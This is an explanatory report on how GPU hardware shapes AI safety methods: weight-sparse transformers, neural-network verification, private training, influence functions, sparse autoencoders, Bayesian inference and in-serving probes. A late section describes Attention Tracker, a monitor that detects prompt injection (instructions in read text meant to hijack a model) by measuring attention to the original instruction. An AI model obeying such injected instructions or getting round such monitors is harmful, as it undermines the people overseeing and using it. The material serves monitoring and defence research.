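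Chip designers agree that the space matters, but their figures suggest a modest penalty. *Enabling Unstructured Sparse Acceleration on Structured Sparse Accelerators* (2024) lists three designs that handle scattered zeros (SIGMA, SCNN and Griffin) and need 32% to 38% more area than dense equivalents. *S2TA* (2021) reports that the extra buffers for scattered zeros increase the energy used per multiplication by 71%. A chip with SIGMA's overhead would have about 73% as many multipliers as a dense chip of the same size. But when only 1% of the weights are nonzero, a dense chip does useful work with 1% of its multiplications, and the sparse chip could do as much useful work by keeping 1.4% of its multipliers busy. Gao and colleagues are probably right that sparse models can't quite match dense ones, but a penalty of less than a factor of two would be far smaller than one of 100 or 1,000.

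That comparison may be too optimistic, because designers have mostly worked with far fewer zeros. *S2TA*, for example, treats 50% zeros as typical for image networks. At 99.9%, moving the activations takes most of the time. Multiplying 4,096 tokens by a dense 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes at least 139 microseconds on an H100. If the chip skipped 99.9% of the multiplications, it would still have to read and write 67 million bytes of activations, which takes 20 microseconds. The speed-up would be about sevenfold instead of a thousandfold, unless the chip kept the activations in its own fast memory between layers or stored the zero activations in a compact format.

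Some hardware already takes advantage of scattered zeros. Cerebras says in *Introducing Sparse Llama* that it designed its exceptionally large AI chips to support zeros in any pattern. Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues (2024), from Cerebras and the software company Neural Magic, describe sparse versions of the seven-billion-weight model Llama 2 in *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment*. With up to 70% of the weights at zero, training on Cerebras's CS-3 sped up by nearly as much as theory allows. Removing 70% of the multiplications can make the arithmetic at most 3.3 times as fast, so the result is little evidence of how much training would speed up with 99.9% of the weights at zero. It also doesn't show whether a CS-3 would train these models more cheaply than GPUs of the same price.

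Results from smaller chips are mixed. *The Sparsity Tax* (Westerink, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling zeros in a small brain-inspired processor. The extra circuits made little difference to the total area, because memory already took up most of it. The most flexible design ran much faster on very sparse networks, but the gain was smaller than the number of zeros would suggest, partly because the design spent time reading positions and divided the work unevenly. IEEE Spectrum's *Better Hardware Could Turn Zeros into AI Heroes* quotes Stanford engineers whose chip handles both sparse and dense calculations. The chip ran eight times as fast as a CPU on average and used one-seventieth of the energy, but this doesn't show whether it would beat a GPU.

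Other designers keep the dense multipliers but handle zero weights more efficiently. *VUSA* (2025) explains that in a standard grid of multipliers, a unit holding a zero weight only passes numbers along. Its design changes the grid so that each unit can take a nonzero weight instead. *Sparse-on-Dense* (2026) proposes storing the weights in compressed form and expanding them just before a dense grid multiplies them. This reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic, and the chip stays fast for ordinary dense models.

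None of these groups tested a transformer with 99.9% of its weights set to zero, so how much of the overhead would remain on the best possible chip is unknown. The area figures suggest a small factor, but moving activations could increase it, and computing dense gradients would add to it during training unless someone changed the algorithm.

### The kernels that OpenAI put off

Early in the project, Gao and colleagues tried changes that would have sped up their experiments by letting them train with sparse kernels. Many of these changes required a code structure that made it harder to try new ideas quickly, so the team prioritized "research velocity" over faster training. In this documented case, the difficulty of fitting a method to the hardware affected a safety project. The decision was sensible because the team didn't yet know whether the method worked, and speeding it up wouldn't have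 helped if it didn't.

They did make some easier improvements. PyTorch finds the largest weights by sorting, which is slow, and the team got large speed-ups by searching for a cut-off value instead. A replication in February 2026 used code that trained models about three times as fast as OpenAI's in its author's tests. Gao and colleagues think the remaining problems are solvable, but they doubt that sparse models can grow much until someone solves them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, still describes the training as compute-intensive and says it is hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

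Coding agents could now write many of these kernels, but they would help less with the optimiser changes, which require experiments to find what can be left out without making the model worse.

### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

An optimiser searching for any small set of parts that can do a task may find one the complete model doesn't use. The February 2026 replication tested this possibility on models trained on simple English stories. Like Gao and colleagues, it found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but the difference was less consistent on one of its three tasks.

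It then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. In the normal version, a sentence began with a person's name and the model had to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes needed for the normal task.

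Pruning could also produce a circuit that worked differently from the model. In one test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the complete model still gave the right word an average probability of 81%. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that failed almost completely on these sentences.

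Gao and colleagues froze the removed nodes at their average values, whereas the replication set them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits. Its author suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but they led to circuits of around 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The results are therefore a stronger argument against looking for the smallest possible circuit than against weight-sparse training. They also don't contradict some of OpenAI's evidence. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the complete model badly damaged its performance, and the prediction about long lists held for the complete model. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness.

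In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one nonzero weight at a time, without pruning, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python rule describing those places, such as "the current word is import or from". To pass, a rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text. In the strictest version of the test, the rule also had to hold across ten samples of new text.

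By that standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable, compared with 9.6% in the replication's sparse model, 1.5% in its dense model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. The fairest comparison is between the replication's two models, because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. It supports the claim that sparsity makes a network easier to interpret, without relying on the disputed pruning method. Most of the sampled weights still failed the test, though, and a rule that describes when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes.

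Another paper from July, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), trained dense and sparse models under the same conditions and found that conclusions about circuits vary with what is extracted and how it is compared. The 16-fold reduction is therefore best read as a result for one pruning method and one set of tasks.

### Bridges from sparse models to dense ones

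Companies are unlikely to replace their models with sparse ones that cost 100 times as much to run, so Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention block and MLP. Each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The goal was for a calculation to begin in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. A bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations.

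In a test with two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, the team found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of predicting a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit for the choice between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect.

Bridges let the dense model keep running at full speed, but someone still has to train a sparse model that imitates it, which would be far too expensive for a leading commercial model. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the sparse model to a narrow but important set of situations, such as those involving deception or refusals. They also hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns in them that recur in larger dense models.

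### Methods that keep the dense arithmetic

Several groups have since looked for sparse structure that doesn't require training with scattered zero weights from the start. The hardware lottery would predict this, but many of these groups also had a reason unrelated to speed, which was to explain models that already existed.

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Draye, Lei and colleagues made attention sparse in models that had already been trained. They gave each pair of tokens a gate that either lets information pass between them or blocks it. They then trained the models further to keep as few gates open as possible while holding the loss below a fixed limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between tokens, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, with seven billion weights, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

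The circuits also became smaller. To account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer, Draye and colleagues needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections than in the original model. On a task that involved copying letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads instead of 61. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's 16-fold reduction, because a connection here is a link between two tokens, not a single weight. The MLPs stayed dense, so the method doesn't simplify what happens inside them. But the weight matrices still run on tensor cores, and the method has worked on a model far larger than any of OpenAI's sparse ones.

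In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues returned to sparse weights, but started from a dense model that was already trained. Their *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* replaces a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For activations h from a sample of text, an algorithm looks for the A and B that minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² while keeping the number of nonzero weights below a limit. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch off these units one by one to find a circuit. They can also run A and B as ordinary dense matrices, because the analysis doesn't require the chip to skip the zeros.

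The team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and compared the resulting model with one trained by OpenAI's sparse method. Both models had 26.8 million nonzero weights.

| Method | Training text, in tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition alone | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then adjusting the nonzero weights | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the beginning | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

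The decomposition therefore matched sparse training with less than 1% of the text, although it benefited from the computation already used to train GPT-2. On two of the four test tasks, the two methods produced about equally good circuits. On the other two, switching off the circuit in the sparsely trained model hardly reduced its performance, while the decomposition still worked.

This was a much easier test than OpenAI's, because about one weight in three was nonzero (about 68% were zero), compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices. Errors add up when many matrices are replaced at once, as GPT-2's loss of 3.90 before the adjustment shows, so success with one matrix doesn't guarantee success with the whole model.

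A fourth approach keeps the weights dense and makes the activations sparse. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations could pass anything on for a given token. A language model described what made individual neurons activate, then predicted from those descriptions when they would activate in new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons (median 12) nearly reproduced the model's prediction.

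The sparse model's MLPs were eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss. A GPU has to compute all 8,192 activations before it can choose the largest eight, so the MLPs need up to eight times as much arithmetic, but nearly all of it is dense matrix multiplication. Using 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. If that relationship held for large models, activation sparsity would take far less compute than sparse weights, which take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense ones. So far, the evidence comes from five-layer models trained only on simple stories.

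## Before-and-after cases: methods rewritten for GPUs or run at full cost

Researchers reduced the GPU time that sparse transformers need by changing the method so that most of its work was dense multiplication. Researchers have made similar changes to other safety methods, some of them years ago, so the later results are known. These cases are better evidence about the hardware lottery than speed measurements alone, because the method's aim stays the same while the GPU time it needs falls.

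### Verifying a network one repair at a time

The first tools for formally verifying neural networks did not use GPUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Most of a neural network is linear, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not. It is linear on each side of zero, so a solver can treat negative and positive inputs as separate cases. A network with n ReLU neurons then has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

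Reluplex delays splitting neurons into two cases, active and inactive. It represents each neuron by two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after, and temporarily allows the pair to not match the ReLU function. It then corrects one mismatch or out-of-range value at a time. It splits a neuron only when these corrections aren't enough, and many neurons never need splitting.

Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that were prototypes for a system to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

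They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, on any chip. Reluplex was also poorly suited to GPUs because each repair depends on the one before it, which leaves little to run in parallel. Many later tools split the problem into cases and solved a linear program for each. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the field's trouble with larger networks to the amount of computation these linear programs need and the difficulty of running them in parallel.

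### Bound propagation on two neurons

Xu and colleagues replaced most of the linear programs with bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute guaranteed limits on a network's output. They illustrate one of its weaknesses with a two-neuron network, which is also small enough to show how the method works.

The network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x). Its output is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. The task is to prove that f is never negative.

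The crudest method tracks only the range of each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so f must lie between −1 and 1. This is too loose, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons always have the same value. Linear bounds do better by keeping x in the formula. If a neuron's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then for any α between 0 and 1:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

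In this case the upper bound is (x + 1)/2. Using the lower bound for the first neuron and the upper bound for the second gives:

f ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − ½)x − ½

If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can fall to −1, which is no improvement. If α is ½, the x cancels out and f is at least −½. Xu and colleagues' program searches for good values of α by following gradients, much as ordinary training does for weights.

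A bound of −½ still doesn't prove the property, so the program splits both neurons into cases.

| First neuron's input | Second neuron's input | Output f | Lower bound for x between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or more | Zero or more | x − x | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Zero or more | 0 − x | −1 |
| Zero or more | Negative | x − 0 | −1 |

The cases with a bound of −1 can't happen, because both neurons have the same input. Simple bound propagation doesn't rule them out, so it would never prove the property. Xu and colleagues therefore kept a linear program as a fallback for when bound propagation can make no further progress.

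*Beta-CROWN* (2021) included the conditions for each case in the bounds themselves. In the last row of the table, the first neuron's input is zero or more, so subtracting βx from f cannot increase it for any β ≥ 0. That gives f ≥ x − βx, and setting β to 1 raises the bound from −1 to 0. In the third row, x is negative, so the program adds βx instead and again reaches 0. The property now holds in every row, without a linear program.

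In a real network, these steps consist mostly of multiplying matrices of bounds by the network's weight matrices, and a GPU can process hundreds of cases in one batch.

### How much of the gain came from the GPU

Xu and colleagues compared their program with BaBSR, a verifier based on linear programs, on image-recognition networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. They also separately tested their two main changes, optimising the values of α and processing cases in batches.

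| Test set | BaBSR, average seconds | New program, average seconds | Speed-up from batches alone | From optimised bounds alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 12 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 44 |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 | 42 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 32 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 634 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 375 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 82 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 35 |

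Each attempt had a one-hour limit, so the results probably understate the improvement on difficult problems. On the deep network, BaBSR ran out of time on 54% of the properties and the new program on 1.6%.

Computing loose bounds in large batches on a GPU was slightly slower than the old method. Tighter bounds made verification 2 to 10 times faster, and batching then made it another 2 to 9 times faster. The new program was much faster than BaBSR even on a single CPU core, and a GPU made it much faster still. Part of the gain therefore came from a better algorithm that would have helped on any machine.

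The hardware still influenced which algorithm made sense. On the easy problems, the new program examined 2,589 cases on average, compared with 585 for BaBSR, because its bounds were often weaker. But it examined about 195 times as many cases per second. On a machine that could not process cases in parallel, the slower, more precise bounds would have looked more attractive.

### GPU verifiers in competition

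The tool that grew out of this work, alpha-beta-CROWN, has won the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2021. The competition is a useful test of how well methods suit different hardware because teams choose between cloud machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while another has 32 and a GPU.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven ranked tools used the machine without a GPU. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the eight highest-ranked tools all used machines with a GPU, though one of them, NNV, used it for only one of its methods. The 2020 winner, nnenum, still runs on CPUs and came eleventh in 2026. Hardware isn't the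 only reason for its low rank, since it entered about half of the benchmarks and gave 58 incorrect answers.

| Tool | Score in the main track, 2026 | Problems settled, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of whom had created nnenum, built the new tool Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It includes its own GPU program for splitting problems into cases. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, and it came within 3% of a tool that a large team had developed over several years. This result provides stronger evidence than the kernel benchmarks did that coding agents can supply the missing engineering for a specialised safety method. But the agents had an advantage because the techniques were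 already published and the competition's problems gave them a clear way to check their work.

### Networks that remain out of reach

The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some image-generating networks in the competition have up to 68 million weights, but only five of their inputs vary. The vision transformers in the benchmark take entire small images as input and have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights.

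Some modest networks are still hard to verify. Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a technique meant to make their robustness easier to prove, then gave the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for the worst network.

Verification can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) applied two techniques used to split large models across GPUs during training. Dividing both the weights and the bounds between two GPUs halved the peak memory on each, but this implementation used crude ranges for some intermediate neurons, and the final bounds on a six-layer network were off by more than 700. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged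 and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, with about 100 lines of code. Techniques developed for large language models could be reused here because verification now relies on the same kind of arithmetic. However, when the program also splits neurons into cases, the stored values of α take more memory than the weights, and dividing the weights doesn't reduce the memory those values use.

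Language models are much harder to verify. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers usually reach large networks only by giving up completeness, so they may return no answer even when a property is true. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a related method to try to certify properties of GPT-2's attention heads, such as whether a head still attends most to the same token when the input changes slightly. On the 355-million-weight version, they certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might be certifiable. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

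These certificates cover only very small changes to the vectors that represent the input. The radius Zhang and colleagues used for calibration was 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover changing even a single word. For deeper layers, they are also weaker than a full proof because they rely on a sampled estimate of the error, multiplied by a safety factor.

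Covering every possible text would be much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, a verifier that treats the model as a black box must check every sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten. A verifier can do better only if the texts follow a structure that it can describe compactly. Many safety properties also lack a precise definition; for example, nobody has a formula that identifies every harmful answer.

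Moving verification to GPUs solved a real problem and changed which tools win. But the main obstacle to verifying large language models is the size of the search, which the hardware lottery doesn't explain.

### One gradient for each example

Private training is a clearer case of missing software. A language model may memorise parts of its training data, including personal information. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the model, which limits what anyone can learn about that example from the finished model.

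The usual method is a modified version of stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights on small batches of data. This version computes a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit C to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights.

Standard software is fast partly because it never computes those separate gradients. For one example, let x be a layer's input and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then δxᵀ. Ordinary training needs only the total for the batch:

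Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ = ΔᵀX

The rows of Δ and X are the individual vectors, so the sum is a single dense matrix product. Keeping the gradients separate would also take far more memory. An MLP matrix that widens a vector from 4,096 to 16,384 numbers has 67 million weights. Storing a separate 16-bit gradient for each of 1,000 examples would take 134 gigabytes for that matrix alone, more than an H100 can hold.

The simple workaround was to process the examples one at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath (2020), in *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization*, cite reports of private training taking 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. In one case, the time rose from 12 minutes to 14 hours. Researchers had asked for better support for years. In 2018, one of PyTorch's creators said that adding it would mean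 changing more than 5,000 lines of code.

Other groups had written special-purpose code for common types of layer, but it didn't cover every design. Subramani and colleagues instead used two general features of JAX. Its vectorised map runs code written for one example on a whole batch at once, and its compiler merges the operations into efficient kernels. They also rebuilt part of TensorFlow Privacy, a popular library, in the same way. The table gives the median time in seconds for one pass through the training data.

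| Network | Ordinary training | Best other private tool | Vectorised and compiled | Remaining slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.9 times |
| Fully connected | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1.05 times |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.42 | 6.5 | 0.53 | 1.3 times |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.7 | 12 | 7.3 | 4.3 times |
| Embedding network | 0.11 | 3.8 | 0.23 | 2.1 times |
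| LSTM, a network for sequences | 3.6 | 407 | 8.2 | 2.3 times |

The LSTM gained the most. With the best earlier tool, privacy made its training about 113 times slower, and the new approach reduced the slowdown to 2.3 times on the same kind of hardware. The convolutional network for photographs gained much less, so the method didn't remove the slowdown everywhere.

JAX already had the necessary features, but when Subramani and colleagues searched the literature, they found only two papers that used it for differential privacy, and neither mentioned its speed advantage. The slowdown had persisted because the popular tools lacked those features and most of the people who needed them hadn't noticed that JAX had them.

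Google engineers soon helped add the improvement to TensorFlow Privacy, and other researchers used the findings to train the language model BERT-Large with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (October 2025) described a Google model with one billion weights, at the time the largest language model with public weights trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Many earlier projects had added privacy only during fine-tuning, a shorter stage at the end of training, which left the original training data unprotected.

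A billion weights is still small for a language model. Even with faster per-example gradients, private training adds noise and limits the size of each gradient, and both can make a model less accurate. This loss of accuracy comes from the privacy guarantee, so it would remain on any chip. Poor software and the trade-off between privacy and accuracy both held back private training, and the JAX work addressed only the software.

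### Influence functions for large models

Influence functions, which trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, also need a separate gradient for each example. Each estimate is the product of the gradient for the behaviour, the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, and the gradient for the training example.

The matrix H is the main difficulty. For the single MLP matrix with 67 million weights, H would have 67 million rows and columns, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, too many for any faster kernel to make practical. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation called EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and replaces that matrix's part of H with a combination of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at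 its outputs. For the same MLP matrix, these have 4,096 and 16,384 rows and together hold about 285 million entries. The program can work with each separately, using ordinary dense matrix operations.

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They still had to compute a new gradient for every training passage they compared, so they first filtered the data for passages likely to matter. In *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), Choe and colleagues compressed the gradients and stored them for reuse, which raised throughput by up to 6,500 times on a Llama model with eight billion weights.

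Most of this progress came from replacing a calculation that is impractical on any existing computer with an approximation that needs less computation and suits GPUs. It therefore doesn't show that GPUs had prevented researchers from using the exact method.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders needed much less rescuing, even though their name suggests the same problem as weight-sparse transformers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula for a common type, the TopK autoencoder:

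z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

In this formula, x is a vector of activations from the language model and the two b terms are learned offsets. The encoder matrix W_enc turns x into a score for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder matrix rebuilds x from the remaining features. The paper's experiments used 64 active features per token.

TopK needs every score, so the encoder's matrix product stays dense. With a million features and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, it takes about 8.2 billion operations per token. At an H100's peak speed, that would take 8.3 microseconds. The decoder needs only the columns for the 64 active features, or about half a million operations.

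Those columns are scattered through memory, but each one contains 4,096 numbers stored next to each other, which a GPU can read efficiently. Reading all 64 columns from main memory at full speed would take about 0.16 microseconds, or 2% of the encoder's time. The weights in a weight-sparse transformer are scattered individually, so they don't form such long runs.

Standard software would still multiply the whole decoder matrix, even where the features are zero. OpenAI researchers wrote custom kernels to avoid this for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 and GPT-4. The kernels also save computation during training. A training step normally needs five large matrix products: the encoder, the decoder, the gradients for both weight matrices, and the gradient for the features. Only the encoder has to remain dense, so the kernels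 can reduce the arithmetic by a factor of nearly five. Researchers could still have studied smaller autoencoders without them.

Training could also waste computation on "dead" features, which the OpenAI researchers defined as features that did not activate in 10 million tokens. They found that adding another training objective left almost no dead features by the end of training. The problem came from how the autoencoder learned, so a different chip would not have fixed it.

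Sparse autoencoders are weak evidence that the hardware lottery suppresses safety methods, and they may show how it favours some. Their most compute-intensive step is the operation GPUs do best, and researchers could start with standard software and write faster kernels later. Running them for live users is a separate problem because serving software has different limits.

### Exact Bayesian inference on hundreds of chips

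Computation was a more basic problem for Bayesian neural networks. Their estimates of uncertainty matter for safety because a model should be less confident when an input is unlike its training data. But computing these estimates exactly means averaging over all plausible networks, an integral over millions of dimensions, so researchers used approximations that needed less computation. When these did badly, nobody could tell whether the Bayesian approach or the approximation was at fault.

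In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues tried to settle this by running close to the full computation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a network's weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means a better fit. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and records where it ends up. If this is repeated for long enough, the recorded positions represent the true distribution of plausible networks.

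Each small step needs a gradient from the entire training set. In one pass through 50,000 images, ordinary training in batches of 100 updates the weights 500 times, while this method takes one step. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over hundreds of TPUs. The arithmetic suits those chips well, so the heavy computation comes from the number of gradients.

On ordinary test data, the Bayesian networks did better than standard training and better than deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. But on shifted data, such as images with added noise, they did surprisingly poorly, and worse than methods that need far less compute. This was unwelcome for safety because researchers most wanted reliable uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data.

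Izmailov and colleagues later found a likely explanation. If a pixel is black in every training image, its value is always zero, so the weights attached to it don't affect how well the network fits the data. A Bayesian network leaves those weights spread over the whole range that seemed plausible before training, while standard training usually includes a penalty that pushes them towards zero. If noise later brightens the pixel, a standard network's output barely changes, but the output of each sampled Bayesian network changes by a different random amount. With 100 such pixels at a value of 1 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total disturbance to a neuron has a standard deviation of 1.

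A different starting assumption about the weights could reduce the poor robustness, so the experiment doesn't rule out Bayesian methods in general. It also used much smaller networks than today's language models. But the problem appeared even when the researchers came as close as they could to the exact calculation, so approximations that take less computation can't fully explain it.

People who would never repeat the full run could also use its nearly exact answer to judge methods that need less compute. Deep ensembles, which many researchers had regarded as a non-Bayesian shortcut, were closer to that answer than standard variational inference, a popular method designed as a Bayesian approximation.

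## Deployed systems: which methods fit inside serving software

A company that wants to check conversations as they happen has to run its safety tools inside a serving engine such as vLLM, which is fast partly because it discards or rearranges the intermediate values that interpretability researchers want to read. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders or verify networks have more freedom, because they can stop a model at any layer and save whatever it has computed. In 2026 several small groups found ways to read these values inside a serving engine without losing much speed, while Google and Anthropic reported how accurate their own probes are and how much compute the probes use.

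### FlashAttention and the missing scores

In the simplest implementation of attention, the GPU writes every attention score to main memory and reads it back for the softmax step. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the table of scores for one attention head has 268 million entries and takes up 537 MB in 16-bit numbers. The model Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the tables for all of them would take up about 550 GB.

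FlashAttention works through the keys and values one block at a time and never stores these tables. Softmax gives a token with score s a share equal to eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the tokens, so the shares can't be computed until every score has been. The kernel therefore keeps two running totals, the sum of eˢ and the sum of eˢ times the value, and divides the second by the first after the last block. To keep the exponentials from growing too large, it also subtracts the highest score so far from each score, and rescales both totals when a higher one appears. The result is exact, but the kernel has already discarded the separate scores when the final sum is ready.

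Some monitors depend on those scores. Attention Tracker looks for prompt injection, where text the model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. It measures how much attention certain heads give to the original instruction, and low attention is a warning sign. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that can run this check in vLLM by saving the queries and keys and recalculating the scores afterwards. The paper's example lists 41 heads and uses only the last token's query, so a prompt of 16,384 tokens needs about 670,000 scores, which is very little work for a GPU.

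Recalculating every score is much slower. For methods that need more than a few rows of the table, Blum and colleagues wrote FlashInspect, a version of FlashAttention that keeps only the scores above a threshold, such as 10% of a token's attention. If eˢ for some key is 3 and the running sum is 10, the key's share so far is 30%, so the kernel records it. If the sum later reaches 40, the final share is only 7.5%, and a second kernel deletes the entry. Because the sum only grows, a key's share can only fall, so the first kernel can safely ignore any key that starts below 10%. At most ten keys per token can end with 10% or more, so the final list for one head has at most 163,840 entries instead of 268 million.

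On Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect increased the time between output tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recalculating the scores. It reduced total throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9%.

### Many users' tokens in one matrix

Continuous batching creates a different problem because the engine combines tokens from many requests into one matrix, with one row per token. It processes long prompts in pieces, while a request that is already generating an answer usually adds one row per step. The table shows a hypothetical step with three requests.

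| Request | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this step | Rows of the matrix | Positions in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a new short prompt | 0 | 4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| B, producing an answer | 57 | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| C, a long prompt in pieces | 512 | 3 | 6–8 | 513–515 |

At the next step, A starts its answer and needs only one row, so B moves up to row 2 and C takes rows 3 to 5. A probe that kept reading row 5 for B would now score C's document, and the company might block B's user because of it.

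Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* how to avoid this. At every step, the engine's scheduler has a list of requests in row order, with the number of tokens already processed and the number in the current step for each request. The software goes down the list, assigns each request its rows, and calculates each token's position. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin that the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2026, does similar bookkeeping.

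Code can find the right row and still read the wrong vector. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer leaves its last addition for the next layer's kernel, which combines it with normalisation to save time. Code that reads the layer's first output therefore gets the MLP's contribution instead of the main vector. A probe would still return a score, with no sign that it came from the wrong numbers. Khatri's software does the addition itself. In Khatri's test on two tiny models, its activations matched those from ordinary PyTorch code to within 0.1%.

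### Recordings that skip the researcher's code

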